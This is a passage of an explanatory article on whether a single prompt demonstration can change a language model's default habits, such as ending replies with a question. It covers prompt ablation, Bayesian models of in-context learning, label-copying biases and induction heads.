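# Whether one example in the prompt can change a language model's default behaviour, and how prompt ablation tests it

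## What a default behaviour, a demonstration and a prompt ablation are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and regular users soon notice their habits, such as opening with praise for the question or closing with an offer to say more. Nothing in the prompt, the text that the model receives, seems to call for these habits. A user who dislikes one can add an example of a better reply to the prompt, after which the habit sometimes disappears at once and sometimes continues. Researchers and developers use prompt ablation to find out what the example did. They remove or replace the example, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and compare the replies.

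### A default is a rate

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the prediction step with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their imaginary model gives the next token "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore differ from the first word and produce quite different texts.

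The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the scores. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that the probability of "all" in the same example rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Close to zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. This is useful for a product demo, but it makes measurements misleading because a token that would otherwise come up 44% of the time now always comes up.

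A model's default behaviour is the distribution of outputs it gives to a class of requests when the prompt neither asks for nor shows a particular way of answering. A single reply is one sample from that distribution. The claim "This model ends its replies with a question" therefore describes how often the model does so, and estimating that rate takes many requests and preferably several replies to each.

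A handful of replies can easily mislead a reader about how a chatbot behaves. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment in which a chatbot ran with sensing of the user's physiology either on or off. On average, 91.9% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing off, compared with 67.9% with sensing on. Despite this drop of 24 percentage points, a person who read three replies from the sensing-on condition would still find a question mark in all three about 31% of the time, if the replies were independent of one another.

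Defaults also differ a great deal between models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI assistants, includes a test of whether they ask clarifying questions. The average score was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 66.9%, but its score fell with almost any addition to the query, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. This sensitivity is unexplained, and the researchers did not see it in other models. It complicates tests of examples, because an example is also an addition to the query, and the rate of a behaviour can change because the prompt got longer, regardless of what the example shows.

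### One request, two prompts

The running example is a chat model that usually ends its replies with a question. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a journalist complained of a similar habit, saying that ChatGPT had ended every answer with an offer of more since the release of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. An explanation of heart valve surgery, for instance, ended with a list of further things ChatGPT could explain "if you want". That offer has no question mark, so an experimenter has to decide beforehand whether it counts as a closing question.

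Suppose the request is "How do I keep cut basil fresh?" A zero-shot prompt contains that question and no example. The model might generate "Stand the stems in a glass of water. Would you like to know how to freeze the leaves?"

The one-shot prompt puts a demonstration before the same request. A demonstration is a worked example made of an input and the output shown for it. Here the input is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and the output is "Harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, then iron the spot through brown paper." The basil request follows, unchanged. Nothing in the prompt mentions closing questions, but the example reply ends after the advice, without one. The example reply is also short, written in the imperative and about housekeeping, and any of those features might affect the next reply too.

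The labels zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 in three conditions. GPT-3 is an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the trained numbers in the network, or weights). Zero-shot prompts held only an instruction in ordinary language, one-shot prompts added a single demonstration, and few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The researchers gave the one-shot condition its own name partly because people often receive tasks as an instruction and one example.

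The model was not trained between those conditions, and only the text changed. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" for a change in a model's outputs caused by material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In a footnote, they said that their terms should cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a pattern from training, and left open which of these the model does. Recognition seems much more likely for a closing question. Any large model has met countless replies that end without one, so the wax example can teach it little and at most indicates which sort of reply fits here.

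A habit such as ending a response with a question can't be marked right or wrong like a TriviaQA answer, so it is measured by how often it occurs. Plotting that rate against the number of demonstrations gives a dose-response curve, whose first two points are the zero-shot and one-shot rates.

### Where the example can stand

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Base models make poor assistants. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The model continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a sensible way to continue a list of requests.

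Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to answer as an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They also train current models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A model could learn to end its replies with a question from the sample responses, if many of them end that way, or from the preference judgements, if the judges tend to favour such replies.

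A chat model's input is divided into turns. The system turn holds the developer's standing instructions, the user turn holds the request, and the assistant turn holds the reply. Special markers separate the turns, but the network processes them all as one sequence of tokens. An experimenter can put a demonstration in three places. It can be quoted in the user turn before the request, or included in the system turn as a sample of the house style. The experimenter can also invent an earlier exchange, writing both a user turn and the assistant turn that answers it, so that the example has the same form as one of the model's own previous replies.

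Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used invented exchanges in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. They studied its persona, which is the character a model speaks as, seen in its self-description, tone and stated values. Each exchange contained a question about whether a statement was something the model would say, and a yes or no answer written on the model's behalf. Results from such exchanges may not hold for an example pasted into the user turn, so it matters which placement an experiment used.

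The system turn makes a model's own default harder to observe, because users of a chat product normally never see it. It can also be long; Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, adds in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the message a user types is only a small part of what the model receives, and that much of the rest comes from the system prompt, memory and stored files. So a habit that appears in an app may come from text the user cannot see. The habit can also change overnight. In mid-March 2026, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", including closing lines that begin "If you want". A product update may change the weights, the hidden text or both, but the user sees only that the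 replies are different. Measuring a model's own default therefore requires access to the model with a system turn that the experimenter has written or left empty.

### The prior and log-odds

The prior is the tendency towards a behaviour that a model has from training, before it sees any demonstration. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually use the zero-shot rate as a proxy, although that rate also depends on the requests and the sampling settings.

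Percentages are a poor scale for comparing how far a demonstration moves different behaviours, and researchers often convert them to log-odds. If p is the probability of the behaviour, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A behaviour that occurs 50% of the time has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. One that occurs 2% of the time has odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and log-odds of about −3.9. The log-odds of a behaviour and its opposite differ only in sign, so a shift is the same size whether the experimenter counts replies that end with a question or replies that do not.

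Log-odds are useful for comparing behaviours that start at different rates. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to only about 5%, which a small experiment would probably miss. A demonstration that appears to do nothing may therefore have shifted the log-odds as much as one that appears to do a lot. In the model of in-context learning that Bigelow and colleagues propose, prior and evidence are added on this scale.

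### Prompt ablation

Ablation was originally a medical word for removal, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Language model researchers use it for a test in which they remove a suspected cause and check whether the effect disappears. In a prompt ablation, the suspected cause is a piece of text that the treatment prompt contains and the control prompt does not. In the running case, the treatment prompt is the basil request preceded by the wax example. The control prompt is the basil request alone or preceded by a neutral demonstration, which matches the wax example in length and format but does not show the behaviour being tested. The example does not change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. The experimenter can therefore run both prompts on the same model as often as the budget allows, provided each run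 starts a new conversation and no memory feature carries text across.

Developers ablate instructions as well as examples. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, in preparation for a new and rather wordy model. The line capped text between actions at 25 words and final responses at 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm, and the line shipped on 16 April 2026. After users complained of worse results, engineers ran further ablations, "removing lines from the system prompt to understand the impact of each line", on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. The earlier tests had missed the drop because they measured other things, and an ablation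 can detect only the effects that its evaluations measure.

"Ablation" can also mean an experiment inside the network. The 2025 draft of the textbook describes one in which Crosbie and Shutova set to zero the output of certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Their models became much worse at learning from demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues compare demonstrations with a related technique, activation steering, which leaves every component in place and adds a chosen quantity to the network's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text. Both methods require access to the network's internals. Prompt ablation requires only sending text and collecting replies, so it also works on closed commercial models, but it cannot identify which component responded to the example.

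Behaviour is prompt-driven if it depends on a particular part of the prompt, and prior-driven if it persists across prompts because of training. These are two ends of a scale, and the habit of ending with a question may well fall somewhere between them. To place it on the scale, we need to know whether one example changes how often the model asks a closing question, and what we can infer from a change, or the lack of one, about where the habit comes from.

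## How one demonstration weighs against the model's prior

A common explanation of in-context learning treats a demonstration as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. A page that opens with one recipe will probably continue with another in the same layout, and a model trained on many such pages gives that continuation a high probability. Similarly, the candle wax example makes it more likely that the text is a series of plain household tips, where each reply stops once the advice is complete. If training made closing questions common, the prior instead makes the reply more likely to end with one. The model's behaviour then depends on how strong the evidence is and how far it has to shift the prior.

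### Inferring the kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues worked this idea out mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). One of their sample prompts consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Short biographies typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The first two lines suggest this type of text, in which "Polish" is the natural next word. Xie and colleagues call the type of text a latent concept because the prompt never names it and the model has to infer it.

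The prediction is then a weighted average over all the concepts that the text might belong to:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood. The prior reflects how common such text was in training, and the likelihood is the probability of the prompt in text of that kind. Each example shifts weight towards the concepts that make it more likely.

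Xie and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, such a predictor arrives at the right answer as the number of examples approaches infinity. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move at random between hidden states and produce a token at each step. The predictor must match the distribution of that text exactly, and each example must reveal more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. Because the proof covers the limit of infinitely many examples, it does not establish what a single example does. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof also does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

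The same researchers trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt (up to 64) and with the length of each example. Extra examples did not help when the training text contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. In this setting, at least, the examples worked by selecting among concepts the network had already learned. Because longer examples improved accuracy, a long example reply may be stronger evidence than a short one, even if both end the same way.

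### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Bigelow and colleagues turned this account into a formula that they could fit to real models. They reduce the concepts to two. Call the target c, such as a particular persona, and everything else c′. After the model has read the examples x, the odds of c are

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first bracket holds the prior odds. The second, known as the Bayes factor, is the number of times more probable the examples are under c than under c′. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

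log-odds after the examples = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The log prior odds do not depend on the examples, so the researchers replace them with a constant, b. To model the Bayes factor, they assume that a concept's log-likelihood drops by a fixed amount with each example whose answer does not match it. If all N examples show the target behaviour, the log-likelihood of c′ drops by N times that amount while that of c does not drop, so the evidence for c grows in proportion to N.

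Real models gain less from each further example, and earlier studies found that the gain shrinks as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this by letting the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A and α are constants. If α is 0, every example counts the same, and the closer α is to 1, the faster the later ones lose value. Adding up N such contributions, with an integral as an approximation to the sum, gives

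log Bayes factor ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

The full formula has one more term, for activation steering. Without steering that term is zero, which leaves

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The rate of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). An intermediate equation in the paper has minus signs in front of both terms. This conflicts with the equation the derivation starts from and, taken literally, would make the behaviour rarer with each added example. The final equation, which the researchers fitted to their data, has the correct signs.

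In this formula, a single demonstration shifts the log-odds by exactly γ, whatever α is, because one raised to any power is one. The discount applies only from the second demonstration onwards.

However, the integral is a poor approximation for such a short sum. If the power law held exactly from the first example, that example would contribute A, which equals γ(1 − α), or 40% less than γ when α is 0.4. The researchers also estimate γ from the whole curve at once, so it may differ from the shift that one example causes. Comparing the zero-shot and one-shot rates directly is safer than inferring the effect from a fitted curve.

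### The same example against two priors

Some invented numbers show how much the prior matters. Let γ be 1.5 and α be 0.4, and let the target behaviour be a reply that ends without a question. One model almost never produces such a reply (b = −4), while another does so about a quarter of the time (b = −1). The formula gives these rates:

| Demonstrations | Rate when b = −4 | Rate when b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
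| 0 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 62% |
| 2 | 15% | 78% |
| 3 | 25% | 87% |
| 4 | 36% | 92% |
| 5 | 48% | 95% |
| 6 | 60% | 97% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% |

The first example multiplies the odds of a plain ending by about 4.5 for both models. This makes plain endings the norm in the second model, but the first still closes with a question more than 92% of the time. Someone who read ten of the first model's replies would have a 45% chance of finding a closing question in every one, and would then probably conclude that the example had no effect.

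Bigelow and colleagues also solve the formula for the number of examples at which the rate passes 50%:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For b = −4 this comes to about 5.1, so the probability is just under half with five examples and above half with six. The number of examples needed grows faster than the strength of the prior, so a prior twice as strong on the log-odds scale, with b = −8, would need about 16.

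### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, of which such a character would endorse half and reject half, so a model could not score well by always answering yes. The researchers used 25 different prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 exchanges answered in character. At each setting they drew 100 random sequences of exchanges, added a new question to each, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the in-character answer.

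For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured rates at r = 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, which is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers. But this does not show that the formula could predict the effect of one example from the effects of several, because the researchers held out only particular steering strengths and fitted the formula to every example count at other strengths.

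The number of examples needed for the shift varied a lot. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. The shift took substantially more examples than with the personas when the researchers rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" among the sentiments of financial sentences. The formula fitted both cases well, at r = 0.98 and r = 0.96. Under the formula, a shift may be slow because the prior is stronger or because each example supplies less evidence.

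Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary habits. The formula covers only whether a behaviour is present or absent. The researchers also picked personas that they expected to reach almost 100% within 128 examples, so habits that demonstrations can't change were unlikely to appear in the data. To save computing time, they ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which can slightly alter a model's outputs. Most importantly for a test of one example, they fitted the curve to averages over 100 sequences. One demonstration can be far more or less persuasive than the average, so the effect of a single wax example may be far from what the curve predicts.

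### Do models really follow Bayes' rule?

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that a network carries out Bayesian inference, since other processes could produce the same shape. More direct tests have given conflicting results. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They then used a linear function of the models' activations to estimate the probability that an ideal Bayesian observer of the sequence would assign to each hidden state. The best fits explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in those probabilities.

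In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise probabilities as evidence arrives in the prompt. Some researchers also cite models' tendency to copy labels from their examples as evidence against the Bayesian account. Both findings may be right about their own settings, because a network could compute the correct quantities internally and still give answers that do not follow from them.

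The result may also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean and a sentence stating roughly where the mean lay. The most precise version of that sentence helped an ideal Bayesian predictor as much as about 35 extra numbers would. All five models tested without reasoning, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, got less than a third of that benefit. They gave the examples too much weight relative to the stated prior. With reasoning on, four of six models predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor.

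The prior in that experiment was a sentence in the prompt rather than a tendency learned in training. The experiment still gives a reason for caution about the persona curves, because Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" without letting the model reason first. A model that reasons before answering might weigh the same examples differently.

The formula is best used to describe average behaviour. It can help an experimenter choose how many examples to test, even though it may not describe the network's internal process.

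### When one example points the wrong way

Real models sometimes do worse with one example than with none, although in the formula a demonstration can only make the demonstrated behaviour more common. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call this pattern early ascent, because the error rises before it falls, and attribute it to the model retrieving the wrong skill.

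One prompt given to GPT-3.5 contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" The intended output was a Korean translation of the second question, but GPT-3.5 produced a Korean sentence meaning that bananas are yellow. The example had changed the language of the output, but the model was still more likely to answer the question than to translate it.

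Lin and Lee prove that early ascent occurs in a simplified setting. Each task is a linear regression, in which the predictor has to work out a number y that is a weighted sum of the numbers in a list x. Training tasks come in clusters, each with its own typical inputs and weights. The predictor is optimal for this mixture of tasks, and the labels in the prompt contain no noise.

Examples affect this predictor by raising the importance of the clusters that fit them, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval, and by adjusting the weights within each cluster, which Lin and Lee call task learning. When the clusters are tight, retrieval happens first.

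A cluster can be closest to the examples because its typical inputs resemble theirs, yet have the wrong weights. Suppose that relying on this cluster alone would give a larger error than the predictor made with no examples. Lin and Lee prove that, if the clusters are tight enough, some number of examples, possibly more than one, will then give a higher error than no examples. In one of their simulations, retrieval of the wrong cluster dominated up to 32 examples, and the error fell only after that.

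The theorem shows that even an ideal learner can make worse predictions after reading correct examples. It does not establish that this happened to GPT-3 on LAMBADA, since language tasks are not linear regressions and no real model is an optimal predictor. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in some of their synthetic data and suspected that the distracting layout of the prompt caused it, and the LAMBADA scores are consistent with either explanation.

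An experiment with GPT-4 comes closer to separating retrieval from learning. Lin and Lee wrote examples that followed "biased addition", a rule that resembles addition but gives different answers. With no examples, 25% of GPT-4's answers agreed with ordinary addition and none with the biased rule. One example raised agreement with ordinary addition to 63.8%, and agreement with the biased rule only to 1.7%. With 16 examples, 83.2% of its answers agreed with the biased rule.

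A single demonstration of an unusual rule mainly made the model follow the familiar rule more often. An experimenter who tested one example and counted only biased answers would have found almost no effect, even though the example had changed a large share of the outputs. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues cannot reproduce this result because it has only two concepts, so any evidence against one is evidence for the other. An example can mislead the model only if there is at least a third possibility, and a real conversation has a great many.

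### Several rules fit the same example

Besides "leave out the closing question", the wax example fits rules such as "keep replies to one sentence" and "leave out the closing question when the topic is housekeeping". If two rules make the example equally probable, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and

p(rule 1 | example) / p(rule 2 | example) = p(rule 1) / p(rule 2)

An example that fits two rules equally well may make both more likely, but it doesn't change their relative probability, which stays as it was after training. More examples of the same kind don't change it either, as long as each fits both rules equally well.

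In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured which rule two versions of GPT-3 tend to follow when the examples in a prompt fit more than one. Each prompt held 16 examples, so the ambiguity came from what the examples had in common, not from how few there were. In one test, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then asked the models to label reviews on which the two rules disagree, such as one praising a steak.

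Given 16 examples that left open whether the labels referred to sentiment or topic, GPT-3 followed sentiment in 92.4% of cases and topic in 7.6%. Adding the instruction "Classify based on the topic" raised the share following topic to 98.9%. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with the words "movie" and "food" had a similar effect, raising it to 99.5%.

Training clearly affected which rule the models followed. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to pick up shallow features like shared words. Text-davinci-002, the version with further training on instructions, preferred the intended meaning. Neither version showed a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as its length or the religion it mentioned. Where the prior was weak like this, changes to the prompt fairly easily changed which feature the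 models used.

Strong preferences were harder to shift, even with examples that removed ambiguity about which rule to follow. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the rule they wanted. In one sentence-pair test, they wanted text-davinci-002 to label pairs by whether the second sentence contained a negation. It did so only 34.7% of the time at first. The eight clarifying examples added 0.7 percentage points, while an explicit instruction added 28.7. When the target was whether the text was a government document or fiction, the clarifying examples added 37.3 points.

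These results come from older models on tasks with only two labels, and newer models may respond better to clarifying examples. They still show that one counterexample does not reliably eliminate a wrong rule, because even eight sometimes had little effect. If the wax example fails to remove the closing question, the habit may be too strong for one example, or the model may have generalised a different feature. A basil reply that became shorter or more imperative but still ended with a question would suggest the second explanation.

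## How one demonstration gets copied

An example can also affect a model without suggesting any rule, because the model may just repeat whatever stood in the answer position. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reported an early case, in which GPT-3 sorted texts from DBPedia, a standard dataset, into 14 topics. The mean accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The paper attributed such drops to the model frequently repeating the class of the one example. If that example was labelled "book", for instance, the model labelled too many of the other texts "book" as well.

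The largest GPT-3's accuracy on the same dataset rose instead, from 22.0% to 79.3%. Across six classification datasets, one example lowered the small version's accuracy on four and the large version's on none. (The paper's text lists a film review dataset among the four, but its results table shows accuracy rising on that dataset and falling on another, CB.) The large version may still have repeated labels too often, but if so, the example helped its accuracy more than the repetition hurt it.

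### Frequent answers and recent answers

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are frequent in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured it on LAMA, a set of factual statements to complete, such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, the small model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time.

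Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. On LAMA, the model gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's 16.1 points too often. Recency could outweigh frequency. When three positive film reviews were followed by a negative one in the prompt, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative. In another test with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative example came first and 51.3%, close to guessing, when the positive one did.

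The answer in a single demonstration is both the most frequent and the most recent in the prompt, so both biases favour it. But the model already prefers some answers before it sees any examples. With no examples, GPT-3 chose "book" on DBPedia 11 times as often as "artist", and it generally favoured labels that are common on the web. An example labelled "artist" therefore has to counter a stronger existing preference than one labelled "book".

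### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, contextual calibration, which estimates a prompt's bias and removes it. In one case, the prompt has two examples, "Subpar acting" labelled Negative and "Beautiful film" labelled Positive, and the experimenter enters "N/A" in place of the next review. Because "N/A" contains no information about a film, an unbiased model would give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8% and Negative 38.2%.

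The experimenter then divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the higher result. A real review that scores 60% Positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. On the log-odds scale, this subtracts a constant, ln(0.618/0.382) or about 0.48, from every prediction made with that prompt. The constant has to be recalculated if the examples or their order change. In their main experiments, the researchers averaged over three content-free inputs instead of using "N/A" alone.

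On DBPedia, calibration raised the small model's one-shot accuracy from 25.9% to 61.6%. The calibrated accuracy with no example was only 38.7%, so the example had contained useful information that the model's repetition of its label was hiding. On CB, however, which tests whether one text follows from another, adding one example lowered the calibrated accuracy from 50.0% to 33.0%.

The method is hard to apply to a closing question because, for free text, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of the answer, and a closing question comes at the end of the reply. An empty request such as "N/A" isn't neutral for this habit either, because the sensible reply is to ask what the user wants.

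### Induction heads

Some attention heads produce this kind of copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in three steps. In a list of opposites such as "hot → cold, big →", some heads first record at each position which token came just before, so the position of "cold" holds a record of the arrow. Next, at the final arrow, another head, called an induction head, attends to earlier positions that hold a record of an arrow, in this case the position of "cold". Finally, the induction head raises the probability of "cold" as the next token.

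The right answer is "small", so copying fails here. The process works on any repeated sequence, including random tokens, and needs only one earlier occurrence, so a single demonstration is enough to trigger it.

### Eight examples with the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested how far labels in the prompt can override the meaning of the text. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters received eight short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled "dog" or "cat", and then a new description of a dog. When all eight labels were "cat", no model preferred "dog" more than 12% of the time, and five of the six preferred it 1% of the time or less. With balanced labels, the models preferred "dog" 51% to 86% of the time. The paper also tested three models on three similar tasks, such as telling hot from cold, with much the same results.

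The balanced condition is a weak baseline. Three of the six models scored between 51% and 56% in this condition, and guessing between two labels gives 50%. Liu reports accuracy of 90% to 100% with no examples for models from all three families tested, so eight examples apparently harmed the smaller models even when the labels were balanced.

With eight "cat" labels in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B, one of the small models, from 0% to 60%. Liu counts the remaining 40 points as an effect that calibration can't remove, but the same model scored only 56% with balanced labels.

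To find where the effect arises, Liu used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three of the 16 layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with eight "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% of the balanced run. Patching four of the model's 128 heads closed most of the gap. But switching off the two heads that contributed most to "cat" didn't reduce the effect, so other heads can probably produce it without them.

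Liu also used the logit lens, which converts the values in a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" was more probable than "cat" almost every time in layers 9 to 11, even after eight "cat" labels, but never by layer 14. The late layers also reversed many correct answers in the balanced condition, where the share of cases with "dog" more probable fell from about 100% to 49%.

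These results come from small base models choosing between single-word labels, with ten test items per class. Two chat models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and uniform labels when given raw text without turn markers. With the usual chat template, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with uniform labels than with balanced ones. The base-model results are therefore a poor guide to ordinary chat.

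### The first example and the eighth

Liu's experiment has no one-shot condition. Every prompt on the published curve has eight examples, four to eight of them labelled "cat". In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. Liu attributes the drop to one more confirming example, but the eighth "cat" label also replaced the only "dog" label in the prompt. Removing the last counterexample may matter more than adding an eighth "cat" label.

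Another of Liu's results supports this reading. A single corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, directly before the test item, but had no effect when it came first. Liu does not name the model. If Qwen3-8B behaves similarly, its 42% may be an average over prompts where the one "dog" label came late and prompts where it came early.

A lone demonstration directly before the request has the same favourable position as that corrective example, and no other examples contradict it. But it also has to convey the form of the answer. Seven labelled descriptions already give the model plenty of evidence that the answer is a single animal word, so the corrective example only has to change which word. The finding that one example can outweigh seven therefore does not measure what one example does alone.

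### Can inference explain the same results?

Liu argues that these results contradict the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. Liu accepts that the account can explain the prompts with eight "cat" labels, which are strong evidence for the rule "always answer cat". The argument rests instead on prompts that used a mixture of five nonsense words as labels (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). These match no concept from training, so in Liu's view a Bayesian predictor should ignore them and answer by meaning. But four models gave the nonsense words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

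The low figure for "dog" is weaker evidence than it looks that the nonsense labels suppressed the correct one. In a version of the task with four animals, three models gave the correct label a probability of 0.2% or less when the prompt had no examples. "Dog" is an unlikely next token unless something in the prompt indicates that the answer is an animal, so the nonsense labels could not have lowered its probability much.

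A Bayesian predictor could also come to predict the nonsense words by inference, if one of its hypotheses is "the answers come from a short list of arbitrary words". Training text contains plenty of such lists, for example product codes. Liu's prompts used five words across eight examples, so three labels were repeats. Suppose the hypothesis that labels describe the animal gives any particular nonsense word a probability of 1 in 50,000. Suppose the list hypothesis gives a word's first appearance the same probability, but each repeat a probability of 1 in 5. Each repeat then raises the odds of the list hypothesis against the animal hypothesis by a factor of 10,000, and all three together raise them by a factor of a trillion. Even if the list hypothesis started out a billion times less probable than the animal hypothesis, it would end up a thousand times as probable.

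Such a predictor would also give some probability to new words. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, sets the chance of an unseen word equal to the share of observations that have occurred only once, here two in eight, or 25%. The models gave 33% to 58% of the probability to words that weren't demonstrated, which fits an open list better than a complete one.

The four-animal task is more direct evidence that models don't always treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list. When the examples used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct but undemonstrated label "dog" a probability of 34.5%, and Qwen3-8B gave it 40.9%. Both probabilities were lower than when "dog" was among the examples, so demonstrated labels had an advantage, but far higher than the 0.2% or less with no examples. Both models had apparently generalised from the three labels to other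 animals. The smaller Pythia-1B gave "dog" only 3.5%.

The Bayesian account can explain any result if hypotheses can be added afterwards. It is testable only if its hypotheses and their prior probabilities are fixed in advance. Liu's experiment is still evidence against a narrow version of the account, in which every hypothesis is about what the labels mean.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian predictor would compute the right answer in its middle layers and then discard it. This doesn't follow, because Bayes' rule constrains only the final probabilities and not the order of the steps that produce them. A network could first identify the animal and only later take account of how the prompt assigns labels.

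The corrective example is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. If the order of the examples carries no information, an ideal predictor gives the same answer in any order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a related requirement, that predictions should not drift on average as a sequence gets longer. Language models met this requirement on short sequences but not on longer ones, and the paper concludes that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. Order does carry some information in ordinary text, where the latest lines are often the best guide to the next. That could justify a mild preference for recent examples, but it hardly justifies letting one example outweigh seven when it comes last and have no effect when it comes first.

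### Learning the task without copying

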